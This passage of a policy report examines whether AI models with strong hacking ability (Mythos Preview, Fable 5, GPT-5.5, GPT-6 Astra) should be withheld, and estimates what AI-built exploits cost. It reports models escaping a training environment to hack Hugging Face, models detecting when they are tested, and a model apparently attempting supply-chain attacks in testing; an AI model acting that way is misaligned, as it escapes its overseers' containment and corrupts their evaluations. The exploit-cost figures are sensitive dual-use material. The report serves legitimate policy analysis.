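Staged access depends most on whether the chosen defenders can fix the software that matters before others catch up. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead might have been enough for Mythos Preview, because companies like Mozilla could use the model to patch their own code. That is plausible for a browser that updates itself, but much too optimistic for a water plant that patches once a quarter. In April, IAPS pointed out that Glasswing seemed to leave out the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric.

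A developer can hold back only its own model, which gains little time if competitors release similar ones. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that within weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos on hacking benchmarks.

### Government review before release

Competition is one reason to involve the government. Another, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt argue, is that AI companies cannot see the whole threat, because they lack classified intelligence and don't know which obscure systems federal agencies rely on. Some of that software was written for the government alone, so Glasswing's partners have no reason to check it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the White House to negotiate early access for agencies, contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, rather than wait for a company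 to pick them.

The June executive order set up a voluntary review. IAPS researchers Rosen and O'Brien welcomed it but asked for four changes in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*. They want testers to have more than 30 days of access, since outside testers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time that companies allow. They want qualified outsiders to share the testing. They also want the review to cover models kept for internal use, because companies often run their strongest models internally long before releasing them. Finally, they want the framework to say how a developer should act on the findings before it passes the model on, because otherwise the developer could release a model even after officials found a serious danger.

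Supporters disagree about which officials should review models. Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop the classified test, and the head of the NSA determines which models count as covered frontier models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would start with voluntary reviews at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing body within NIST, because they think security agencies lean towards secrecy and central control. They also worry that if the government reacts harshly to whatever it happens to hear about, a company that finds something dangerous in its next model may keep quiet. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino want Congress to establish CAISI in law and give it at least $84 million a year.

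Government review depends most on testers being able to measure the jump in ability before release. Rosen and Covino acknowledge that this is hard. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, benchmarks stop distinguishing between models almost as soon as people write them, and testers tend to underestimate how much extra software around a model can improve its performance. A bad test could lead the government to hold back a harmless model or clear a dangerous one, and outsiders would find either mistake hard to notice if the test were secret.

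### A legal power to block a model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, goes further in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that his company favoured transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and detailed rules would probably have missed them. He now thinks Mythos Preview has settled that question for cybersecurity. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator can keep on the ground until they pass a safety test. Under his proposal, outside testers would have to examine each large model for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

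Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company offers several possible designs for the blocking power and admits there is "much room for debate" about them. In one, the agency could act only on specific failures, such as a missing evaluation or an independent evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion of a model's danger. It would also have to persuade a court.

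Amodei writes that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, including his own. He wants checks on both, including protection against political favouritism. A sceptic might add that a company which already holds models back has a commercial interest in making its rivals do the same, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. How Anthropic was treated in June illustrates why the checks on government matter.

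According to LawAI, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that she came to support the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act because of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. She had negotiated the discussion draft with Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

The proposed threshold for blocking a model is high. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, a model would have to pose an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack is one of three causes that would count. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* also uses 50 deaths or serious injuries in its definition of catastrophic risk. These numbers suit a biological weapon better than hacking, where much of the harm comes from many separate break-ins at places like hospitals. It isn't obvious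 that Mythos Preview, the model that prompted this debate, would have met the test.

The case for a power to block releases depends most on the claim that nobody can take a release back. A government that can order a hosted model offline when trouble starts has less need to forbid its release, and Amodei's own plan includes reversing releases. The claim is strongest for open weights, but an American agency cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing them, and small developers would fall outside Anthropic's size limits. Anthropic expects AI hacking ability to spread "well beyond the handful of developers" that its rules would cover.

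Amodei also concedes that regulators often lack the information they need. He says Anthropic's own voluntary safety rules have shown how easily most of the effort spent following a fixed list can go to things that matter little. He also suggests that cyber risks may be easier to manage than severe biological ones, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. On that view, hacking is the first reason to create a power to block models, but it may not be the best one.

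### What a delay costs

Ee and Kraprayoon accept that withholding a model also withholds its benefits, some of which could save lives. Restricting access also divides organisations into those that have the model and those that don't, and it makes a developer's claims hard to check, since outsiders who might dispute that the model is dangerous can't use it. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt add that a restricted model is an attractive target for theft, and that its safety depends on the security of every partner with access. Price could exclude some defenders even after a company grants them access, because Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

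The delay would be short. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models are about eight months behind the leading ones. In April, IAPS estimated that China could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. Ee and Kraprayoon compare a wasted delay to China's "zero Covid" policy. It kept the virus out for two years, but too few elderly people got vaccinated in that time, and the policy ended in a wave of deaths.

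They therefore want the government to use the time to help the weakest defenders. It would decide which services to protect first, pay for tools that a water utility can run, and send engineers to install them. Anthropic similarly wants Congress to fund CISA and its partners to handle 10 to 100 times as many vulnerability reports as they do now, and to process each one in less than a week.

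## The case for wide access

Most of the opponents of restriction quoted here work in computer security. They agree with supporters of restriction that the new models are good at finding flaws and that rivals will soon match them, but they think withholding a model hurts defenders more than attackers. Some of their reasons would count against almost any restriction, while others are objections to how the government acted in June.

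### Defenders get more out of the same model

Joshua Saxe started the team at Meta that tested the company's models for hacking ability, and later co-founded a security company. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us…*, argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack. Control probably matters most because it lets defenders check code before release, an advantage Carlini and colleagues also stress. Saxe later told ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast, that a Google team had found and fixed thousands of bugs this way, apparently before attackers could exploit them. He recalled that the bugs were in the Chrome browser.

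Defenders also control their own networks. Saxe says even the largest technology companies have only dozens or scores of people watching for intruders, and expects AI agents to follow up the alerts nobody has time for. This work doesn't involve finding new vulnerabilities, but defenders also lose help with it when a government forces a general-purpose model offline.

Defenders were also doing badly before AI arrived. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe recalls that when his employers had testers try to break into their networks, the testers succeeded alarmingly often. If a skilled team can already get into almost any company, more zero-days would help it little, while the company's overworked engineers could use a lot of help. This argument is fairly convincing for skilled attackers, but supporters of restriction worry more about people who couldn't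 break in before. Saxe partly concedes this, telling ChinaTalk that weaker national hacking programmes might benefit more than the best ones, and that groups with no programme might suddenly have one.

He wants the models to be available to junior engineers, hobbyists and graduate students as well as large companies. Somebody has to build reliable tools around a model before it can defend a network, and university researchers did much of the early work on fuzzing. IAPS, which favours managed access, acknowledges that strict schemes shut out independent researchers and small security firms that have the skill to contribute but no large institution behind them.

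Like Carlini and colleagues, Saxe points to fuzzing as a precedent. He adds Metasploit (a free collection of ready-made exploits) and Kali Linux (an operating system with hacking tools already installed), and he thinks defenders benefited more than attackers each time. The comparison is imperfect because those tools worked best for people who already understood hacking, whereas Mythos Preview also worked for engineers with no security training.

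Saxe still wants developers to monitor their hosted models, detect abuse and respond quickly. He writes that he would support locking down a model if there were evidence for doing so, by which he means a surge in successful break-ins. He has not seen one. He is less certain about the future than his essays suggest. In the ChinaTalk interview he said policymakers should imagine three roughly equal possibilities: nothing changes, cybercrime gets somewhat worse, or attackers suddenly have armies of agents.

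He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, but for a different reason. He fears that democracies will come to depend on Chinese models that run commands on their servers, and he considers this a greater danger than the extra help open weights would give attackers. The monitoring he recommends for hosted models would not work for open-weight ones.

### Attackers can use something else

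On 14 June, two days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published the open letter protesting the export controls, addressed to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported 54 signatories. By the time SC Media covered the letter, it had 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives.

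The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. By their account, the bypass that alarmed officials only let Fable 5 review code for security problems, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the open Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could also do. They reasoned that attackers who lost Fable 5 could switch to another model, while defenders would lose their best tool. Saxe adds that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on hosted models, because the developers' staff watch for abuse and block it. Open models, which the signatories put only months behind the best American ones, are not monitored this way, and attackers can train them further for hacking.

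Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the research paper on the bypass at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she reports that the researchers used code containing known or deliberately planted flaws. The model produced repairs and, after several manual steps, scripts to test them. Moussouris considers this everyday defensive work and argues that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

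Moussouris had seen an export control go wrong in a similar way. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list in wording so broad that it accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response. She served on the American expert group that spent years renegotiating the text before winning exemptions for defenders.

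The claim that attackers avoid monitored services is only partly true. IAPS report that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in 2025 to automate 80 to 90 percent of an operation. SC Media quotes two critics of the open letter. The security veteran Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the export controls, accused some signatories of playing down a danger they had earlier emphasised. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, said the letter's statements "contradict each other" and noted that most defenders would have no access to Mythos even without the controls.

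The signatories' position has a tension, because if criminals can make do with GPT-5.5 in place of Fable 5, hospitals presumably can too, and then they lose little without Fable 5. Stamos partly answers this in Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, an interview from a few days after the order. He said Fable 5 had looked very promising for automating security operations and detecting intrusions. Defenders might therefore be worse off without it even if other models found the same bugs.

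In the same interview, Stamos said Mythos does "really well" at writing working exploits, and that Amazon had not claimed to get Fable 5 to produce full exploit chains, which combine several steps into a complete attack. He would accept written safety rules if the government applied them fairly and enforced them only against the ability to create full, usable chains. So the argument from substitutes is stronger for finding flaws than for writing exploits, at least until open models catch up. Stamos expected free Chinese models to be "way past" Mythos within a year. If they take longer, a restriction on exploit writing would remain useful for longer.

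### What sudden controls do to trust

Someone could reject both of those arguments and still think the government acted badly in June. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, supports some restrictions on China but objects to how Washington imposed the June export controls. In *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, he describes the administration's earlier plan as a race to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar models. He thinks the controls risked wasting that time and gave allies a reason to distrust American AI.

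Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Ferren partly blames Anthropic, which had apologised on 11 June for silently limiting Fable 5's answers to users suspected of trying to copy the model. He argues that allies will not adopt a model that its developer can secretly weaken or that the US government can cut off without warning.

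The United States also benefits militarily when Japan can secure its power, water and communications, because American bases there depend on them. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, makes a similar point about allies' infrastructure to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*. He compares the controls to those of the early 1990s, when American rules treated encryption as a munition and companies could not freely export some products they could sell at home. The Clinton administration later loosened many of those rules.

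Businesses also have reasons to worry. Stamos contrasts Anthropic with Boeing, which knows why regulators have grounded a plane and what it must do to get it flying again. Few companies had built Fable 5 into important systems, because it had been on sale for only a few days. If the government had withdrawn the older Opus 4.8 instead, he says, company systems around the world would have failed, because most firms have never tested a backup model. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, says European and Asian customers are now looking for "less erratic" suppliers, though he gives no figures.

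The damage may be smaller than these warnings suggest. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading figures called the restrictions an own goal, but also that trust between European and American security professionals remained strong after years of joint operations. The extent of any lasting harm will depend on whether Washington imposes such restrictions again.

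Ferren would have the government limit China's access to advanced chips and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. He also accepts that officials and developers may sometimes need to restrict a model, provided they decide together, openly and consistently. Lewis asks for evidence of risk, and says that if officials had secret evidence, they should have released some of it. A published standard with advance notice and exemptions for allies would probably meet most of these objections.

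### Measuring before acting

In May, before the executive order and the export controls, Tom Uren argued that the government should wait and gather facts. Uren (2026), in *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation*, published by Lawfare, wanted officials to find out:

- how many zero-days each new model turns up, how severe they are, and whether the number is rising or falling;
- whether vendors are actually fixing them;
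- how well older and open-weight models find vulnerabilities;
- whether the leading developers are behaving responsibly.

Uren had reason to think officials were acting without this information. The White House was reportedly opposing Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 companies, but had not objected to GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.5 might be better than Mythos Preview at security tasks.

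Uren also cites Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, who rediscovered bugs that Mythos had found by running older commercial and open-weight models inside software that organised their work. Uren concludes that keeping Mythos or GPT-5.5 within an approved group for 90 days would probably achieve little. But Provos is an expert. He showed that an expert with an older model can come close to a novice with a new one, which leaves open how much the new model helps the novice.

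Some answers to Uren's questions would support restriction. Holding back the next model would make sense if each new model exposed more severe flaws that older models could not find, and vendors fell behind on fixing them.

Saxe proposes a permanent "cyber observatory" to collect such facts. He told ChinaTalk that no part of the American government tracks how attackers and defenders are using AI, and that donors would pay for the work if a suitable person ran it. The staff would have to estimate much of the data because ransomware gangs do not publish their methods. IAPS, which is on the other side of the debate, wants a similar federal Bureau of Cyber Statistics. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) warns that AI hacking ability is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure it, and that there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating it.

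Waiting for data is therefore risky too, because attackers might do serious harm before a trend shows up in the figures. Figures collected while developers hold back their strongest models also can't show what would have happened if everyone had access to those models.

### Building attackers in order to test defences

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) go further in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, saying that defenders need AI agents that can attack. They argue that an AI agent can try thousands of targets cheaply, so a criminal can make money even if most attempts fail. Safeguards don't stop someone who controls an open-weight model. Ordinary defensive tools can list a system's flaws but are poor at predicting how an attacker will use them.

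Companies already hire people to break into their systems so they can find weaknesses before attackers do. Zhuo and colleagues want AI agents that can do this at the scale of AI attacks. They call for tests that cover a whole attack, including steps that current benchmarks leave out, such as combining exploits. They also want researchers to train agents on realistic hacking exercises instead of relying on fixed sequences of instructions written by experts.

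This argument supports building dangerous models, but it doesn't show that everyone should have them. Zhuo and colleagues would grade each version by its measured ability and confine the attacking agents to audited cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems. Researchers would use what these agents learned to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and would release the defensive agents. This plan is in some ways closer to staged access than to what Saxe wants.

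It also depends on the isolation holding. In an incident Saxe described to ChinaTalk, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Saxe said well-known security measures would have prevented it, which suggests that isolation can work but that the people running it may not implement it properly.

Zhuo and colleagues accept that criminals may be slow to adopt AI agents because the agents are unreliable, but they argue that early phishing kits were also unreliable and still made money.

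### Whether defenders will move fast enough

Much of the case for wide access assumes that defenders will use the models once they have them. Saxe himself writes that the important questions are who adopts these abilities, how, and how fast. His critics reply that the number of defenders is therefore a poor guide to the balance between attack and defence.

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. None of these steps requires AI. Murphy and Stone add that firms tend to spend heavily on security only after a successful attack.

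The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies another obstacle. There are no standard ways to assure the quality of AI security tools, so organisations that depend on reliability find them hard to adopt. The National Academies expect attackers to gain more in the near term, because AI can speed up much of an attacker's work, while checking alerts and installing patches require people in different teams to coordinate. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, more than eight in ten experts said AI would very likely improve every defensive task they were asked about, but 57% said it was currently helping attackers more.

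Saxe answers that criminal gangs are businesses too, and that there is no reason to expect a gang in Belarus to adopt AI faster than the consulting firm Deloitte. But some defenders have far fewer resources than Deloitte. In the same interview, he describes regional hospital networks where security is the job of one IT person and another who may have learned some of it.

The objection about adoption speed weakens Saxe's head count more than it weakens his case against restriction. A hospital that can't use a model on open sale won't get much done during a three-month delay either, unless someone helps it. OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that defenders have only a limited time to strengthen hospitals, water plants and other services. Ferren thinks the government should pay for defenders' access where AI companies' need for profit gets in the way,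 and arrange tests of neglected open-source projects and industrial control systems.

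## How far the cost and time of building an exploit have fallen

Supporters of restriction say that attackers used to be short of experts and no longer need them. Stamos and the other signatories of the June open letter reply that attackers can get much the same help from models already on sale. Both claims are partly about price, and since April 2026 AI developers, university researchers and independent testers have published enough prices to check them. Most of these prices cover only what a customer would pay to run the model, not the wages of the people who set up the test.

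### What an exploit used to take

The older figures are rough. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, told Carlini and colleagues that some exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

The first figure appears to be calendar time, like the 59 days between Microsoft's fix and the WannaCry attack. It may include weeks when nobody was working on the flaw, so dividing it by a model's running time would exaggerate the speed-up. The testers' estimate is a better comparison because it covers only working time, but it is a guess rather than a timed result.

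Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a given flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser, even if Google has already patched the flaw. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) is a test built from 41 flaws that carry this bounty. The bounty is roughly a market price, though it doesn't exactly match the cost of the work because whoever comes second gets nothing. It is still a much better comparison for the results below than the millions of dollars that brokers offer for iPhone zero-days, which pay for secrecy and a complete attack.

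### The $50 bug

Anthropic's April results include a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which Carlini and colleagues found by making a thousand runs over its code at a total cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but they warn that this smaller number "only makes sense with full hindsight".

Each run was assigned a different file to concentrate on, and nobody knew in advance which file held the flaw. An average run cost less than $20, so $50 would have bought two or three runs, which would almost certainly have missed it. A better estimate of the cost of finding the flaw is about $20,000, though this is somewhat too high because the other runs produced several dozen lesser findings. If "several dozen" means about forty, each finding cost roughly $500.

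The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a computer remotely, which can do real damage, but not take control of it. Carlini and colleagues also spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, a widely used video library. The model found several important vulnerabilities, but the researchers think the 16-year-old one they describe in detail would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

A project that Anthropic supported in 2025 shows the same problem more simply. In a simulation, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 search for flaws in 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. It found two previously unknown flaws, at about $1,740 each, and exploiting them would have yielded $3,694, a profit of $218 before labour costs. Counting only the two successful searches would put the cost at $2.44 instead of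 $3,476.

Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no remote exploit, the kind an attacker would most want, because the system's other protections held. At the price per run of the OpenBSD search, those scans would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. The model did write several exploits that work for someone who already has an account on the machine.

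Anthropic also reports that one Linux exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000, which is again the cost of a successful attempt. The researchers gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those, and the researchers then chose two impressive ones to write up. Both require a setting that is turned off on most well-protected machines.

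### How often the model succeeds

The cost of a working exploit depends mainly on how many attempts fail, and the failure rate varies greatly with what the model is given at the start.

In the test on Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and Opus 4.6 produced two. Both models started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found, and the 181 are successful attempts, not different flaws. Mythos Preview got partial control in another 29 attempts. The test left out some protections, including the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised part of the browser away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic doesn't say how much the test cost.

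The same model looks much weaker when it has to find the flaws itself. Carlini and colleagues ran it once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points where outside data comes into open-source programs. It took full control of ten programs, or about one in every 700 runs. Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

Cheng and colleagues report results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 known vulnerabilities that several universities assembled. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The testers switched off several standard protections, so success rates would be lower on ordinary machines. Still, the tenfold gap is striking because Anthropic released the two models a few months apart.

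### From a patch to a working exploit

An attacker who starts from a patch skips most of the search. The June study by Xiao and colleagues measured how much this helps.

The tests began with 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each patch, the model received the public code change, the severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access. It had three attempts per patch, each limited to three million tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure and charge for a model's work. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 14 patches and a working exploit for 8. Opus 4.8, a model on general sale, produced a proof of concept for 11 and a working exploit for 2 with its safeguards off.

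The fastest proof of concept took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took 40 minutes or less. The eight exploits took from just under an hour to about 12 hours. These times are for the fastest successful attempt on each patch, with each patch timed separately. An attacker would therefore have to work on all the patches at once to get all eight exploits in 12 hours. Somebody renting a model can easily do that, unlike a criminal group with one good engineer.

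Success also depends partly on luck. When Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each proof of concept, it succeeded every time on only 7 of the 18 patches, and Opus 4.8 did so on only one.

Xiao and colleagues then tested the model on 21 Windows flaws that Microsoft had patched in January and February 2026. All allow "privilege escalation", in which someone with an ordinary account on a machine takes full control of it. The model worked from the compiled program and a partial reconstruction of the code, which standard tools had prepared in about two hours. It triggered 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200. It then wrote eight complete exploits for $15,700. No other model wrote a complete exploit, though Opus 4.8 came close several times.

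At each stage, the researchers paid for three attempts at each of 21 flaws, or 63 in total. A crash cost about $35 per attempt and $122 per success. A full exploit cost about $249 per attempt and $1,960 per success, or roughly $2,240 per success if the attacker also has to pay for the crash stage. A single attempt would probably have failed.

The $2,000 average also applies only if the attacker will take whichever exploit he can get. For 13 of the 21 flaws, three attempts produced no full exploit. The average is a poor guide to what an attacker will have to pay if he needs one of those 13 because it is the one his target has left unpatched.

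Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and wrote a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues say Microsoft calibrates the ratings to human researchers. An administrator who uses them to decide which patches can wait may now be delaying urgent ones.

### The price on a harder target

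Lee and Brumley left V8's standard protections on, including an internal barrier that confines the damage from a flaw in the engine. They gave each model the patch and up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one tool use. A program, not another AI model, checked each exploit, which had to work three times, each with a different memory layout. A full success meant running the attacker's own code inside the engine, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking over a browser tab.

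Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws, at an average of $204 per run. With three runs per flaw, the whole test cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 for each flaw it exploited. That is about a seventh of Google's $10,000 bounty. Cheng and colleagues quote Lee as saying that, for one flaw, the model carried out a plan that he and another expert had discussed and dismissed as too complex.

In this test, Mythos Preview exploited one flaw in all three runs, at a median cost of $43. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited the same flaw once for $17.80, using OpenAI's own coding tool.

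A model that costs less to run does not necessarily produce cheaper exploits. The Decoder reports that a full set of runs cost about $3,075 for GPT-5.5 and $36,428 for Mythos Preview, which received hints in this version. GPT-5.5 fully exploited only two flaws, at about $1,540 each. Lee and Brumley credit Mythos Preview with 16 in the version with hints, or about $2,280 each. Two successes are too few to show which model is cheaper per exploit, but the twelvefold difference in total cost mostly reflects how many fewer flaws GPT-5.5 exploited.

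| Test | Source | Total cost | Attempts | Successes | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search of OpenBSD | Carlini and colleagues | under $20,000 | 1,000 runs | 1 critical flaw, several dozen lesser findings | under $20 | under $20,000 for the critical flaw |
| Search of smart contracts | Anthropic | $3,476 | 2,849 contracts | 2 exploited flaws | $1.22 | $1,738 |
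| Windows crashes from patches | Xiao and colleagues | $2,200 | 63 | 18 flaws | $35 | $122 |
| Windows full exploits from patches | Xiao and colleagues | $15,700 | 63 | 8 flaws | $249 | $1,963 |
| V8 exploits from patches, no hints | Lee and Brumley | about $25,000 | 123 | 18 flaws | $204 | about $1,400 |

The last two rows come from different targets, researchers and rules, but the cost in both was between $1,000 and $2,000. A couple of thousand dollars is therefore a reasonable estimate of what it cost in mid-2026 to turn a known flaw in well-defended software into a working exploit using Mythos Preview.

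### Finding flaws was already cheap

Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview advanced exploitation more clearly than discovery rests partly on an index that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. Epoch drew a trend line through the models released since early 2025. On that trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived about seven months later than it did (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend (interval: 1 to 5 months).

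In some early comparisons, the two models performed equally well. Epoch explain that testers had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and that several benchmarks were too easy to show a difference between the models. Mythos Preview's results depended on the version tested. It failed to complete the simulated attack on an industrial control system in the first British government tests, but the version that Anthropic gave its partners completed it in three of ten attempts in a later test.

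Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploitation. No benchmark for finding flaws was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch looked at real-world data. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A much better model may explain the increase, but Anthropic was also giving Project Glasswing's partners up to $100 million in free use. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending.

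The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview arrived. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems in a more advanced way than the earlier tools had. This is good evidence that older tools could clean up a codebase, but weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, since the earlier scans may have left few vulnerabilities to find.

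AISLE, a security startup, showed that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's achievements. A flaw is easier to recognise once somebody knows it is there, so the result doesn't show that a small model would have found these flaws by searching a whole operating system. But it suggests that the necessary understanding was already common, and that much of the remaining work was lengthy searching, which defenders can pay for and split among many machines.

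Anthropic's own work with Opus 4.6 supports this. While its staff checked and reported the first Firefox flaw, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the program, so checking was already slower than finding.

Mythos Preview seems to have made reported flaws cheaper to check. Epoch conclude that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by exploiting it. When Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand, they gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model had. The prices in the table exclude human review, which may cost a maintainer more than the search.

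The cost of finding flaws has continued to fall. In *The falling cost of a hack*, Xint, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, tested commercially available models on one critical V8 flaw that was not in their training data. An earlier model ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. Xint knew the flaw was there, so $4.24 is a hindsight price, like the $50 for OpenBSD. But the models were given the same task, so the results still show a tenfold fall in cost in two months.

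### Later models, up to December

In May the best publicly available model fully exploited one or two of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. In June OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on the benchmark while generating about a third as many tokens. By autumn its successor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 100%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the benchmark supplies the flaw, the patch and the debugging tools, and that it counted what the model achieved across five attempts per flaw. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model could find and attack a flaw in a complete browser by itself.

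*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports results from challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. At the same price per token, its successful runs would also have cost substantially less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that comparison leaves out failed runs. GPT-6 Astra did not solve most of the medium and hard challenges, and neither model solved any in the top category.

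In November OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a specialist model of the same name. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*, the model scored 48.5% on that benchmark, found 81 severe flaws in Firefox and wrote 948 exploits for Linux, and OpenAI approves each of its first users. Mythos Preview had 157 successes on ExploitGym, or 17.5%. The benchmark's creators told Epoch that only 60 to 70% of its flaws allow a full exploit, even with the protections off. If OpenAI used similar settings, GPT-6 Cyber exploited about three-quarters of the flaws it could have. On 2 December Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute.

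Open-weight models have lowered the cost more than any of these, because anyone can run them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), can build complete exploits unaided. KrASIA reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from 24.4% for the previous version, although Zhipu only trained the same base model further. Zhipu says GLM-5.3 is better at finding and confirming flaws than at exploiting them deeply. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six or seven months earlier on Epoch's index.

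The most realistic cost figure so far comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The researchers, working at Epoch AI, had GLM-5.3 attack the complete Firefox browser with its protections on, using fixes that Mozilla had made public but not yet shipped. The model compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could have read files on a user's computer if the user just opened a web page. Compromising each version cost about $1,000 and took 12 to 48 hours.

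Before reaching that point, they had to build a realistic test environment and try out their methods. They spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, or about $17,000 for each version compromised. A criminal would also have to pay for some preparation, but could spread that one-time cost over every later attack. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so the next attack may cost more than $1,000.

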